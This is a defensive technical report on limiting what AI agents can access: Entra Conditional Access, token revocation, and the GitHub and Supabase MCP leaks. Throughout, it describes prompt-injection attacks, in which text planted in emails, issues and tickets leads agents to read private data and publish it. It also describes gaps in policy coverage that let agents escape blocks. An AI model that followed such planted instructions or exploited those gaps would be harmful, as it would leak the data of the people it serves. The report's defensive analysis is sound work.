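# Least-privilege access controls for AI agents: conditional access and data-loss rules

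## How an agent gets access, and how its output can be manipulated

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its output triggers actions such as opening a file, searching a mailbox or sending a message. An agent used for office work is of little use without access to the organisation's mail and documents. This access creates a security problem because a language model follows instructions written in ordinary language, and an outsider can put instructions into an email or web page that the agent will later read. If the model follows them, the agent acts for the outsider with the organisation's permissions.

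Developers train models to ignore such instructions, which helps. Organisations also rely on an older defence, the principle of least privilege, which holds that a program or person should have only the access a task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. Software outside the model enforces this limit, so the limit can hold even when the model fails. Conditional access rules, for instance, set which users and agents may access a service, and in what circumstances. Data-loss prevention (DLP) rules identify sensitive content, such as a file tagged "Confidential", and stop software from processing or moving it in forbidden ways.

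Suppose an assistant prepares a weekly supplier report for a purchasing officer who can open 40,000 files on the company's systems. The report requires 12 of those files, mostly price lists and delivery records, and the week's emails from suppliers. One of the emails contains instructions below the signature for the assistant to collect other files and send them to an outside address.

### From text to action

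Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, describe agents as models that work on a user's task by calling tools in a loop. For the supplier report, the harness, which is the program that runs the agent, first combines the developer's instructions, a description of each tool and the officer's request into a single text. The model then continues this text. When the continuation has the form of a tool call, such as a request to open last month's delivery record, the harness sends the request to the company's file service with a credential. The service checks the credential and returns the file. The harness adds the file's contents to the text and runs the model again, repeating the process until the model finishes the report.

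The model only proposes actions, such as opening a file, and ordinary software carries them out with a credential that the model need not see. In *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, OpenAI recommends keeping credentials out of the text that the model works from. Rules outside the model can therefore block a proposed action in the harness, before the request goes out, or at the service that receives it.

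### Whose permissions the agent uses

The credential is usually an access token, a short-lived digital pass that an identity service issues to one identity for one service. Microsoft's tokens specify that service and last 60 to 90 minutes by default. A token also carries scopes, which are permissions such as "read mail" or "read files" that determine what its holder may do there.

What a scope allows depends on whether the agent acts for a user or in its own right. Under delegated access, the agent acts with the permissions of the user it serves. An application that holds Microsoft's Files.Read.All as a delegated permission can read only the files that the signed-in user can open, which for the purchasing officer means 40,000. An application that holds the same permission in its own right, with no user signed in, can read every file in the organisation, and only an administrator can approve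 that kind of grant. Microsoft also offers a permission that works like Files.Read.All but covers a single file, so an administrator could in principle give the assistant access to only the 12 files.

An agent may also have its own identity, a directory account that rules and logs can refer to. Microsoft distinguishes assistive agents, which act for a signed-in user, from autonomous agents, which run in the background under their own identity. It advises against giving an agent an ordinary employee account, partly because access policies written for people do not apply correctly to agents.

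Scopes are coarse even when an administrator chooses them well. OpenAI describes an agent that processes invoices and finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. The agent tries to renew the subscription to continue its work. The vendor and amount fall within the payment rules, but nobody authorised the agent to enter into a contract. A payment scope can't separate permission to make a payment from permission to agree to a contract.

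### Instructions planted in the data

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in text that a model reads, such as the supplier's email, and the model follows them. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term, named it after SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them (*The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, 2025). Programmers have largely solved SQL injection with parameterised queries, which use the difference in how a database engine processes commands and stored values to guarantee that it never runs a visitor's input as a command.

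Language models have no built-in separation between instructions and data. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that a model only predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far. The officer's request and the supplier's email reach it as one sequence. Developers can lower the odds of a successful attack by training a model to prioritize the user's instructions, marking outside content with special tags, or running a detector over incoming text. David C objects that these methods impose a distinction that the underlying technology lacks, and he doubts that anyone will ever eliminate prompt injection the way programmers eliminated SQL injection.

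A further difficulty is that users often want an agent to act on what it reads. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, an agent asked to summarise a software issue reads on the page that it depends on another issue and decides to summarise both. Tool documentation is also meant to change what an agent does. These cases differ from an attack in where the text came from and how far it shifts the task, and current agents have poor information about where text came from.

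*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. An attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and the attack met set conditions for concealment. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, about 3% of attempts. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Participants had an easier job than most real attackers because they could see the whole conversation. But real attackers can try repeatedly. If attempts were independent, 200 emails at a 0.5% success rate would have about a 63% chance of at least one success.

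Other tests produced much higher figures. On a set of legal tasks in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a testing environment for attacks on agents, planted instructions succeeded in 66.2% of cases against GPT-5.2 and 9.5% against Claude Opus 4.6, each running in its own maker's agent software. One of the most effective attacks, which swapped the recipient of a confidential email, had success rates of up to 88.2%. A model can also have a low rate without being robust. Attacks on the openly available model OSS-120B succeeded 30.9% of the time, less often than on the GPT models, because it could not take in enough text and missed some of the planted instructions.

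The two sets of numbers measure different things, so averaging them would not be useful. Every model in both sets has a rate above zero, which is the relevant fact for a defender.

### The confused deputy, and two principles from 1975

Engineers had met this kind of failure long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy told a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Engineers had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so it could record usage statistics there, but the directory also held the company's billing records. When one customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging output, the operating system checked the compiler's permission and allowed the write, and the billing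 information was lost.

The customer had no right to access that file, but the compiler did. Hardy argued that the problem arose because the compiler had authority from both the customer and the company but could not indicate which it was using for a given request. Checking file names would not have helped much, because new sensitive files kept appearing and some customers had legitimate reasons to use the directory. Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The customer would then have needed a capability for the billing file before directing the compiler to it.

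A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone else tricks into using it. The purchasing assistant is one, because its instruction comes from the supplier's email and its authority comes from the officer's token. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. In Hardy's compiler, a programmer could trace each write to a particular line of code and decide which authority it should use. But an agent's harness attaches the same token to every call, and nothing in the model's output reliably shows whether the officer's words or the supplier's led to that call.

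*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) draws its remedy from Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Two of the older paper's eight design principles matter most here. Least privilege limits the damage from an accident or error, whatever its cause, because a program can misuse only the access it has. Complete mediation requires a check of authority on every access to every object, even the hundredth access to the same file. Under that principle, any system that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check should be treated with suspicion. An access token is such a result, so a service that accepts a token for 90 minutes may be relying on a decision that the company would no longer make.

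### The containment argument

Put together, these ideas give an argument for trusting an agent with access even though nobody can fully trust its model. It has four premises:

1. The model may be hijacked, meaning that its output may serve an attacker.
2. Something outside the model enforces a limit on what the agent can do.
3. Every route from the model to data, and from the model to the outside world, passes that limit.
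4. What the limit still permits is harmless.

If all four premises hold, a hijacked agent can do no serious harm. The competition results above make the first premise hard to dispute. That premise explains why the limit is needed, and the other three must hold for the limit to work.

Enforcement has to sit outside the model because a model's compliance is probabilistic. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast this with the processor features that stop a computer from running data as if it were code. Those features work every time, so engineers build other defences on top of them. A guard that refuses improper requests 99% of the time still lets 1% through, and attackers can automate the search for requests that succeed. An instruction such as "never send files outside the company" is useful guidance to a model, but it does not enforce the rule. Nor does a second model that reviews the first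 one's actions, if it is the only barrier.

It is hard to ensure that every route an agent can take passes through the limit. Some agents operate a web browser through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks cannot distinguish posting a comment from ordering goods. ceLLMate, a research system that Christodorescu and colleagues describe, instead applies its rules to the messages between browser and website, because every click that has an effect produces one. An agent can also gain new routes after an administrator approves it. OpenAI warns that an update may give write access to a connector (a packaged link between an agent and an outside service) that was previously read-only.

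Whether the remainder is harmless depends on how closely the limit fits the task, and often nobody knows the task in advance. An agent commenting on one software issue needs write access to one comment box. If the user then asks for a summary, the agent needs different access, and by then the model's input may already contain an attacker's words. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) makes a similar point about plans, since an agent may discover which files it needs only after reading the first few. The supplier report is an easy case because it uses the same 12 files every week.

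The following sections use products, incidents and experiments to test each premise. EchoLeak, an attack that extracted data from Microsoft's office assistant, is mainly evidence about whether every route passes through the limit. Experiments with permissions written for a single task help show what a hijacked agent can do within those permissions.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

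An attacker can steal data without fully controlling an agent. Willison identifies three conditions that together make this possible: the agent can read private data, it takes in content that an attacker can influence, and it can communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out. A designer can prevent the theft by removing any one of them.

Of these conditions, people most often underestimate the agent's ability to send data out. Email is the obvious route, but Willison points out that an agent can also leak data by requesting any web address, loading an image from the attacker's server, or showing a link that the user clicks, because the address itself can contain the stolen text. He lists cases in products from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Slack and others since 2023. He reports that the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route for sending data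 out, though the models remained open to planted instructions.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the same idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs (A), it has access to sensitive systems or private data (B), and it can change state or communicate externally (C). If an agent needs all three, a person should approve its actions or another reliable check should validate them. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it also covers damage that involves no external communication, such as deleting records.

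For the supplier report, the rule allows three designs. The assistant could ignore mail from unknown senders (keeping B and C), though this does little against a supplier the company already knows. It could work without the company's files (A and C), but then it couldn't produce the report. Or it could read everything it needs and send only to the officer, with a person's approval required for anything else (A and B). The last option is the practical one, and its security depends entirely on the control over sending. Meta concedes that people may approve a warning without reading it, and presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

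A stricter idea, which David C credits to an exchange between Willison and the developer Baibhav Bista, is to reduce a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. The supplier isn't allowed to open any of the officer's files, so the assistant couldn't open them either after reading the supplier's email. This would stop the attack, but the assistant couldn't complete the report unless the company split the work between separate sessions.

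### What the hijacked assistant can reach

An agent's blast radius is everything it could read, change or send if someone hijacked it. Reading and sending need separate counts because, as Zhou and Zhang observe, permission to open a document need not include permission to send it. For simplicity, the count includes files but not the officer's mailbox, which would increase it.

| The assistant can read | It can send to | Worst result of the planted instructions |
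|---|---|---|
| 40,000 files | any address | Any of the 40,000 files leaves the company |
| 12 files | any address | Up to 12 files leave, including rival suppliers' prices |
| 40,000 files | the officer only | No file leaves by email, but material from any of the 40,000 can end up in the report |
| 12 files | the officer only | No file leaves by email, but the report itself can be false |

Limiting the assistant to the files it needs cuts the number of exposed files by a factor of more than 3,000, but that figure slightly overstates the protection. An attacker who is also a supplier probably cares most about competitors' prices, which are in the 12 files the report requires. Least privilege protects the payroll and the legal correspondence, but those 12 files stay exposed as long as the assistant can write to any address.

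Narrowing the assistant's permission to send reduces the number of files that leave by email to zero, but it doesn't limit what the assistant reads. OpenAI makes this point about an agent that drafts replies to customers, noting that approval before sending does not undo a sensitive read or prevent disclosure through another permitted path. If the assistant has read 40,000 files and the officer forwards its report to a colleague or a supplier, the report may contain some of what it read. The zero also covers only email, and data could still leave through a web link or a remote image if the report can contain one.

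An assistant's access also depends on how long its credentials last. A token issued to the assistant once a week that expires after 90 minutes is valid for less than 1% of the week, whereas a permanent key is always valid. Stopping the assistant does not cancel a token already in use, so a company that discovers the attack has to revoke the token separately.

Even if the assistant is limited to 12 files, one recipient and a short-lived token, the supplier can still influence its report. The planted paragraph might tell the assistant to leave out late deliveries or describe a competitor as unreliable. Every access check would pass, because the assistant would read only permitted files and write only to the officer. Meta's rule does not cover misinformation in an agent's response, which Meta classes as a lower-consequence outcome. But this outcome may matter most to a purchasing officer who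 awards contracts based on the report.

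## Microsoft Entra Conditional Access: deciding which agents get a token

Microsoft Entra ID, the directory and sign-in service behind Microsoft 365, issues the access tokens that an agent needs to open a SharePoint file or search a mailbox. Before it issues a token, it evaluates the organisation's Conditional Access policies, which are if-then rules. Companies first used these rules for employees. A rule typically requires everyone who signs in to provide a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Microsoft has extended the system to agents through Entra Agent ID, the part of the directory that gives agents their own accounts.

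Conditional Access runs outside the model, as the containment argument requires. How well it protects against a hijacked agent depends on the argument's other two premises, that every route passes through the limit and that everything the limit permits is harmless.

### From request to token

When the supplier-report assistant needs a delivery record, Microsoft's documentation describes this sequence:

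1. The assistant asks Entra ID for a token for the file service.
2. Entra ID evaluates the policies that apply to this requester and this service.
3. If the request satisfies them, Entra ID issues the token. Otherwise it refuses.
4. The assistant sends the token to the file service with its request for the record.
5. The file service validates the token and uses the information in it to decide whether to return the record.

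Each token has exactly one subject (the identity that receives it) and one audience (the service that will accept it). If the assistant also needs the company's ordering system, it has to request a second token for it, and Entra ID evaluates the policies again. A token that Microsoft issues to an agent contains its scopes and, for logging, the agent's own ID.

In the fifth step, the service checks the token without contacting Entra ID. ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), a series of tests by a German security firm, explains that the service verifies the signature against Entra ID's public key and reads the expiry time and permissions from the token itself. Microsoft's reason is that calling Entra ID for every request would not scale. A policy that an administrator switches on at 10:05 therefore normally has no effect on a token that Entra ID issued at 10:00.

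Entra ID evaluates the policies whenever it issues or refreshes a token. With Microsoft's default token lifetime, an agent that works all day is checked about once an hour for each service, however many files it opens. This falls far short of Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principle that every access should be checked. Some services partly make up for this with continuous access evaluation, in which Entra ID notifies the service of events such as a disabled account so that it can reject a token before it expires.

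### Whom a policy has to name

A policy applies only if it covers the token's subject, which depends on how the company has set up the agent. The supplier report could run in three ways.

In the most common arrangement, the purchasing officer signs in to the assistant. The sign-in produces a token whose audience is the assistant, so the assistant can't use it at the file service. The assistant exchanges that token with Entra ID for one whose audience is the file service and whose subject is still the officer. Microsoft calls this the on-behalf-of flow. Entra ID evaluates Conditional Access during the exchange, but it looks for policies that name the officer or one of the officer's groups.

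Alternatively, the assistant could run at six every Friday morning with no user signed in. It then requests tokens as itself, and the subject is its agent identity.

Finally, the company might want suppliers to write to the assistant directly. The assistant then needs a mailbox, which requires a user account, so an administrator creates one and links it to the agent identity. When the assistant signs in with this account, the subject is the account, which Conditional Access treats as a different kind of identity from the agent identity.

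| How the assistant runs | Token's subject | The policy must name | A policy with no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer signs in and asks for the report | The officer | The officer or a group | One that names the agent identity |
| On a schedule, as itself | The agent identity | The agent identity, its blueprint or its attributes | One that names all users |
| Through its own mailbox account | The agent's user account | Agents' user accounts | One that names all users, the agent identity or its blueprint |

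For example, an administrator who reads about the planted email might try to stop the assistant with a policy that blocks its agent identity from all resources. The Friday run fails, so the policy appears to work. On Monday the officer opens the assistant and asks for the report. Entra ID issues the token because its subject is now the officer, whom the policy doesn't cover. The assistant then reads the supplier's email with access to the officer's 40,000 files. Microsoft has added an explicit statement to its documentation that selecting an agent identity does not cover on-behalf-of traffic, according to Entra Diff's change log, *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*.

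To close this route, the administrator needs a policy that stops people from signing in to the agent. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* supplies a template. Stronger sign-in rules for the officer would not help, because the attacker's words arrive in the mail after the officer has authorised the assistant to read it. If the company demands a phone code before that authorisation, the officer will supply it, because the officer is genuine.

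When an agent has a mailbox account, policies assigned to users do not cover that account, whether they target all users, a group or a directory role, as also noted in Entra Diff's log. The gap is easy to miss because the account is in the user directory and Microsoft recommends that every organisation have a baseline policy covering all users. Administrators have to select agents' user accounts separately, an option that Microsoft labels a preview in its documentation.

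Groups make the mismatch worse. *Microsoft Entra agent users can join your dynamic groups* (2026) describes how an agent's account can enter a dynamic group, whose membership the directory determines from attributes such as department. If someone sets the assistant's department to "Purchasing", the account joins the purchasing group and can receive the group's software licences. Companies also use groups to grant access to files, so the account could gain the group's access while remaining exempt from Conditional Access policies written for the same group.

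### Blocking all agents except approved ones

Conditional Access can only restrict access. If no policy applies, Entra ID by default allows every token request from an agent that has the required permissions. Microsoft warns that a company without a blocking policy has no enforcement boundary on autonomous agents.

Administrators also have far fewer rules to choose from for agents than for people. Microsoft's *Target agent identities in Conditional Access policies* lists one condition for agent identities, the agent's risk level, and one control, blocking access. A scheduled agent can't enter a phone code or switch to a company laptop, as a person can. Agents' user accounts have a few more options, such as a requirement that the agent run on a managed cloud PC, but these do not suit agents that run directly on a cloud platform and have no device to inspect.

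Because blocking is the only control, applying least privilege means blocking everything and listing exceptions. The left-hand policy below follows the company-wide version that Microsoft documents, and the right-hand policy restricts the assistant's access further.

| Field | Company-wide policy | Policy for the supplier report |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | All agent identities, except the supplier-report assistant | The supplier-report assistant |
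| Target resources | All resources | All resources, except Microsoft Graph |
| Conditions | None | None |
| Access control | Block | Block |
| Mode | Report-only, then on | Report-only, then on |

The company needs both policies. The left-hand policy blocks agents that nobody has approved, but it exempts the assistant, which can still request a token for any service, including payroll. The right-hand policy blocks every service except Microsoft Graph, the common interface through which programs reach mail, files and other Microsoft 365 data. Entra ID evaluates all the policies that apply to a request, and a block in any of them is enough to deny the token. Report-only mode records what a policy would have done without enforcing it, so the administrator can find out before Friday morning whether the policy matches anything.

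Naming agents one at a time is impractical for a company with hundreds. A policy can instead name a blueprint, the template from which Entra ID derives agent identities, to cover every agent made from it, including future ones. This is useful for blocking agents, but an exception for a blueprint is riskier because it approves agents that don't exist yet.

Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) reports that, in the company's tests, an agent's credentials could only be stored on its blueprint, while its permissions were mostly assigned to the agent itself. Anyone who obtains the blueprint's credential may therefore be able to sign in as any of its agents. The blueprint can also always create new agents, even if no administrator has visibly granted it that permission. If the policy exempts the blueprint, those new agents are exempt from the start. Exempting individual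 agents instead prevents this, but it doesn't stop someone with the blueprint's credential from signing in as an exempt agent.

A policy can also select agents by custom security attributes, which are labels that the company defines. Microsoft's example is an approval status with values such as New, In_Review and Finance_Approved. Resources can have labels too, so a policy can block every agent from the finance systems unless its status is Finance_Approved. This also blocks agents that nobody has labelled, which a policy that blocks only agents labelled New would let through. Anyone who can edit the labels can approve agents.

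The permissions in an agent's token determine what it may do at the service. The supplier-report policy permits a token for Microsoft Graph, and the permissions in that token might cover 12 files or every mailbox in the company. Microsoft blocks agents from getting some of the most powerful permissions, such as reading all chats. Compass Security tried to assign 1,041 permissions across 79 services to an agent and succeeded with 944. Six of those were Graph permissions that Compass classes as dangerous, and at least one had much the same effect as a permission that Microsoft blocks. An agent can also inherit permissions from its blueprint, and these do not appear on the agent's own directory entry. An administrator who reviews only that entry before approving the agent may miss most of what it can do.

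These policies now also require a licence for Agent 365, Microsoft's management product for agents. Microsoft's documentation changed from "will require" to "requires" on 7 August 2026, according to Entra Diff's *Licensing Conditional Access* (2026). As of November 2026, a company needs either Microsoft 365 E7, which includes Agent 365, or Agent 365 plus at least Entra ID P1 or Microsoft 365 E3. Policies that use the agent's risk level need the higher Entra ID P2 or Microsoft 365 E5.

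### Blocking an agent after something looks wrong

The risk level comes from ID Protection, a Microsoft service that learns each agent's normal activity and flags departures from it. The signals Microsoft lists include requests for services the agent does not usually use, a jump in sign-ins, and failed attempts to access resources it isn't allowed to use. An agent can also be rated risky if it acts for a user whose account is under suspicion, or if an administrator marks it as compromised.

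Entra ID keeps issuing tokens to an agent it lists as high risk unless a policy blocks high-risk agents. Microsoft documents a policy that blocks all agent identities from all resources when their agent risk is "High". Agents' user accounts need a separate policy, and Microsoft's example for them starts blocking at medium risk. Microsoft's *Design Conditional Access Posture for Agents* says the company also provides ready-made policies that block high-risk agents automatically.

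These signals are better at detecting some attacks than others. The planted email might tell the assistant to search the officer's files for contracts and mail them out. The assistant uses file and mail access every Friday, so neither service is unfamiliar, and it may already hold the token it needs, in which case there is no extra sign-in. An instruction to fetch salaries from the payroll system would be easier to detect, because the assistant has never used that system and the request would probably fail.

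The other weakness is that, as of May 2026, all of ID Protection's detections for agents ran offline, so they flagged an agent some time after the activity. An agent can search for data and send it out in a message within a minute, in which case the block comes too late to stop that theft but can still stop the next one.

Even if access is blocked quickly, a token that Entra ID has already issued keeps working until it expires, unless continuous access evaluation covers it. At ten files a second, a script with a new 90-minute token could copy all 40,000 of the officer's files in 67 minutes.

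ERNW tested continuous access evaluation by obtaining tokens for 780 of Microsoft's own services. Of the 740 it could inspect, 33 (about 4.5%) supported the feature. Azure Storage and Azure Key Vault were among those that did not. Where the feature was supported, SharePoint and Teams usually rejected a revoked token within 10 to 40 seconds, Exchange often took up to five minutes, and Microsoft Graph took anywhere from a few seconds to several minutes. These times are rough because ERNW made only three measurements for each combination, but they fit Microsoft's warning of delays of up to 15 minutes.

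Two details reduce the benefit further. A program must ask for this protection when it requests a token, and Microsoft's own programs regularly failed to do so in ERNW's tests. Protected tokens can also last up to 28 hours, on the theory that quick revocation makes expiry less important. Only 7 of the 33 services issued tokens that long, but for those, a missed event leaves a token usable for more than a day. For people's accounts, administrators can bring the lifetime back to 60 to 90 minutes by setting a sign-in frequency in a policy.

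ERNW's revocation tests used user accounts, so they apply most directly to an assistant that acts for the officer. Coverage is more limited for software that signs in as itself. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, continuous access evaluation then works only for requests to Microsoft Graph, and only if the developer has opted in. Disabling or deleting the application's account triggers it, as does a high risk rating. The page covers accounts for a company's own applications and does not mention agent identities, which Microsoft builds on the same kind of account. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) describes how an administrator can mark an application as compromised to cut off its access at once, provided its tokens support this.

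### Requests that never reach Entra ID

Microsoft documents several kinds of access to which Conditional Access doesn't apply. The most important is the API key, a fixed secret that a program presents directly to a service. An agent that uses one never requests a token from Entra ID, so no Conditional Access policy can block it. The GitHub and Supabase leaks of 2025, which the next section covers, involved credentials outside Entra ID.

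If a company builds a tool for its agents, a developer must register it as an application in the directory before an administrator can target it in a policy. Conditional Access also does not apply when an organisation uses security defaults, Microsoft's basic set of protections for customers who don't write their own policies. No policy can stop a blueprint from obtaining a token to create new agents, but a policy that blocks all unapproved agents will block the new agents when they request their own tokens.

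People can also reach some agents without going through Entra ID. Microsoft's guidance describes agents that require no sign-in and answer anyone who finds their web address. A stranger can then use whatever access the agent has. Entra ID would still evaluate the agent's own token requests, but those would come from an approved agent requesting access to its usual service.

### What the decision leaves out

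Suppose none of these gaps exists. The assistant is on the approved list, its risk level is low, its only permitted service is Microsoft Graph, and every policy names the right subject. On Friday it requests and receives a token, then opens the supplier's email. The email contains planted instructions to find rival suppliers' contracts and send them to an outside address. The assistant makes these requests with the same token it uses for the report. The token's signature is valid, and its subject and audience are correct. If its permissions cover reading the files and sending mail, Graph carries out the requests.

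Entra ID decides on the basis of who is asking, for which service, and at what risk level. It does not consider the email that led the model to make the request, or the purpose of the request, so even checking every minute would usually give the same answer. In guidance from July 2026, Microsoft advises that every service behind an agent recheck roles and scopes on each call. This catches an agent that exceeds its permissions, but a hijacked assistant can do a lot of damage within them.

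Conditional Access also cannot separate reading from sending when both go through one service. A policy that permits Microsoft Graph permits requests both to read mail and to send it. Graph has separate permission scopes for reading and sending, but none of these limits the assistant to a single recipient. The smallest blast radius in the purchasing example depended on an assistant that could send only to the officer. Rules about the content of files and messages belong to data-loss prevention, which works after Entra ID has granted access.

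Conditional Access sharply limits how many services a hijacked agent can reach. ERNW's 780 tokens came from sign-ins to five Microsoft programs, which suggests how much access a single session may give. Under the supplier-report policy, the assistant can get a token for only one service. Even a persuasive planted email cannot get it a token for the payroll system, because the refusal does not depend on the model. The estimated 63% chance that at least one of 200 malicious emails succeeds would still apply to the mail and files behind Graph, but not to payroll, unless someone has saved a payroll export among the officer's files.

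This limit matters more for an agent with many connections. Microsoft points out in its July guidance that access to mail, files, a ticketing system or a code repository may look harmless on its own, but an agent with all four can combine the data in ways nobody approved. An administrator can forbid that combination in a policy without predicting how an attacker would use it.

Conditional Access also lets the company end an attack that has lasted longer than a few minutes. Once a policy blocks the agent, or an administrator disables it, Entra ID issues it no more tokens, and any it still holds expire, so a planted email that would have worked every Friday works only once. Disabling an agent does not remove its permissions, but only suspends them until someone enables it again. A company that suspects an agent had too much access therefore has to remove the permissions separately.

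Google Cloud's system resembles Microsoft's. Google Cloud's *Agent Identity overview* explains that each agent gets its own identity, to which administrators attach rules that allow or deny access. A further boundary can cap the resources the agent may reach, whatever its other permissions. Google also ties each token to a certificate held by the agent, so a thief who copies the token can't use it elsewhere. Google Cloud's *Context-Aware Access agent security* shows how a developer can switch this protection off. The protection doesn't stop a hijacked agent, which uses its token from the proper place. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, instead checks each tool call at a gateway between the agent and its tools, a feature it released for general use in March 2026. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that the gateway refuses every call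 unless a rule permits it, and that rules can refer to the details of the call, for example to allow a refund only below $500. For the supplier report, a similar rule could allow the email tool only when the recipient is the officer, which an Entra policy cannot express. The rule would cover only calls that go through the gateway, so a company would have to make sure the assistant had no other way to send mail.

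## Developer tokens that covered too much: the GitHub and Supabase leaks of 2025

Developers often connect an agent to a service by creating an API key on the service's website and pasting it into the agent's settings. Such a key bypasses Conditional Access, so a hijacked agent can do whatever the key permits. In 2025 two security companies, Invariant Labs and General Analysis, demonstrated this with keys that allowed far more than the task required.

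### The Model Context Protocol and its keys

Both demonstrations used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. An MCP server is a program that offers a service's functions to any compatible agent as a list of tools, such as "open a pull request" or "run a database query", and carries out the agent's calls. The application that runs the agent, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor, is the client.

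The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees MCP, says the standard's designers originally had in mind one application talking to a server program on the same computer. A local server still needs a credential for the outside service, and a key in a configuration file is the easiest way to supply one. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey of public GitHub pages that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, 2,117 of which still worked. It also cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, in which 88% needed a credential and 53% relied on fixed keys. Only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard that lets a user approve access in a browser and gives the client a token with defined scopes.

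Servers that clients reach over the internet more often use OAuth, but they also more often have no authentication. Of the 7,973 servers in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026), 30% used OAuth, 29% used a fixed key and 41% let anyone call their tools.

Anyone who copies a fixed key can use it until someone revokes it. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) describes companies that give one key to all their staff. Replacing the key then means changing every employee's settings, and every action appears in the logs under the same identity.

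None of this violates the standard. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), makes authorisation optional. It recommends an OAuth procedure for servers on the web and directs local servers to take their credentials from the computer they run on.

### GitHub: from a public bug report to private files

GitHub stores software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. Anyone with an account can usually file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), the researchers set up a test account with one public repository, containing a simple Pacman game, and several private ones. They connected Claude Desktop to the account through GitHub's official MCP server. The attack had four steps, and each used a different part of the available access:

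1. The attacker files an issue with planted instructions on the public repository. This requires no special access.
2. The owner asks the agent to look at the repository's open issues. The agent reads them, using the key's permission to read the public repository.
3. The agent follows the planted instructions and opens the private repositories, using the key's permission to read everything the owner can.
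4. The agent puts what it found in a pull request, a proposed change to the code, on the public repository. This uses the key's permission to write there, and anyone can read the result.

The pull request disclosed the names of private projects, along with the owner's salary and plan to move to South America. The model was Claude 4 Opus, then a new release. By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching the calls.

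The server worked as its developers intended. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could see private information because the server uses the user's own account. The owner was entitled to make every request, so Invariant Labs argues that GitHub cannot solve the problem by patching the server.

Invariant Labs proposes limiting an agent to one repository per session. Software between the agent and the server compares the repository named in each call with those in earlier calls, and refuses the call if they differ. When the attack runs again under this rule, the agent still reads the malicious issue, but its request for a private repository fails, so it has nothing private to publish.

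The attacker still controls an agent that can write to the public repository. The agent could post a false bug report or propose a harmful change. If the key also allows changes without review, the agent could alter the code that other people download.

GitHub also offers keys that cover a single repository, as a commenter in the discussion *GitHub MCP exploited* pointed out. With such a key, GitHub refuses the request for the private repository, so the protection does not depend on extra software. But the developer has to choose the repository in advance and needs a new key for each project. Invariant Labs' rule avoids that choice because the agent's first call determines the repository. However, a tool that searches the whole account may not name any repository, so the rule's author would have to block it separately. Both limits also prevent legitimate work across projects, such as updating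 a private application after a change to the public library it uses.

### Supabase: a key exempt from the database's rules

Supabase hosts databases for application developers. Its databases support row-level security, which lets developers write rules that determine which rows of a table each user can read or change. A company can keep all its support tickets in one table and still show each customer only their own. The database applies these rules to every query, which is close to the complete mediation that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, except that an administrative role called service_role is exempt.

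*Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) summarises a demonstration in which General Analysis gave an agent a key with this role. An attacker posing as a customer files a support ticket containing instructions for the agent. A developer then asks the agent in Cursor to list the latest tickets. The agent reads the planted instructions and opens a protected table of integration tokens, which are secrets for connecting to other services. It adds the table's contents to the ticket as a new message, and the attacker reads them on the normal customer page.

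The developer's request needed permission to read only one table. The attack also needed permission to add a message and to read the table of secrets, which the row-level rules would have denied to a customer. The service_role key granted both. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) notes that monitoring could have caught the attack, since no normal support task would involve the secrets table.

Supabase objects in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that MCP does not bypass row-level security policies, which "remain fully enforced", but adds that the server may run with higher privileges, as it did here. The two accounts are compatible, because the database enforced its rules and the rules exempted the agent's role. Supabase also says that no customer has reported a leak through MCP, so the case shows that the attack is possible, not that criminals have used it.

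A developer could narrow the key by making it read-only or by putting it under row-level rules that allow access only to support tickets. The table shows what happens when the same malicious ticket reaches an agent with each key.

| Agent's key | Reads the secrets | Writes to the ticket | What the attacker can still achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt from the rules, can write | Yes | Yes | The secrets appear in the ticket |
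| Exempt from the rules, read-only | Yes | No | The secrets enter the agent's session and could leave through another tool |
| Under the rules, can write | No | Yes | Other customers' tickets could appear in the attacker's ticket |
| Under the rules, read-only | No | No | The agent could give the developer a false summary, or send ticket text out through another tool |

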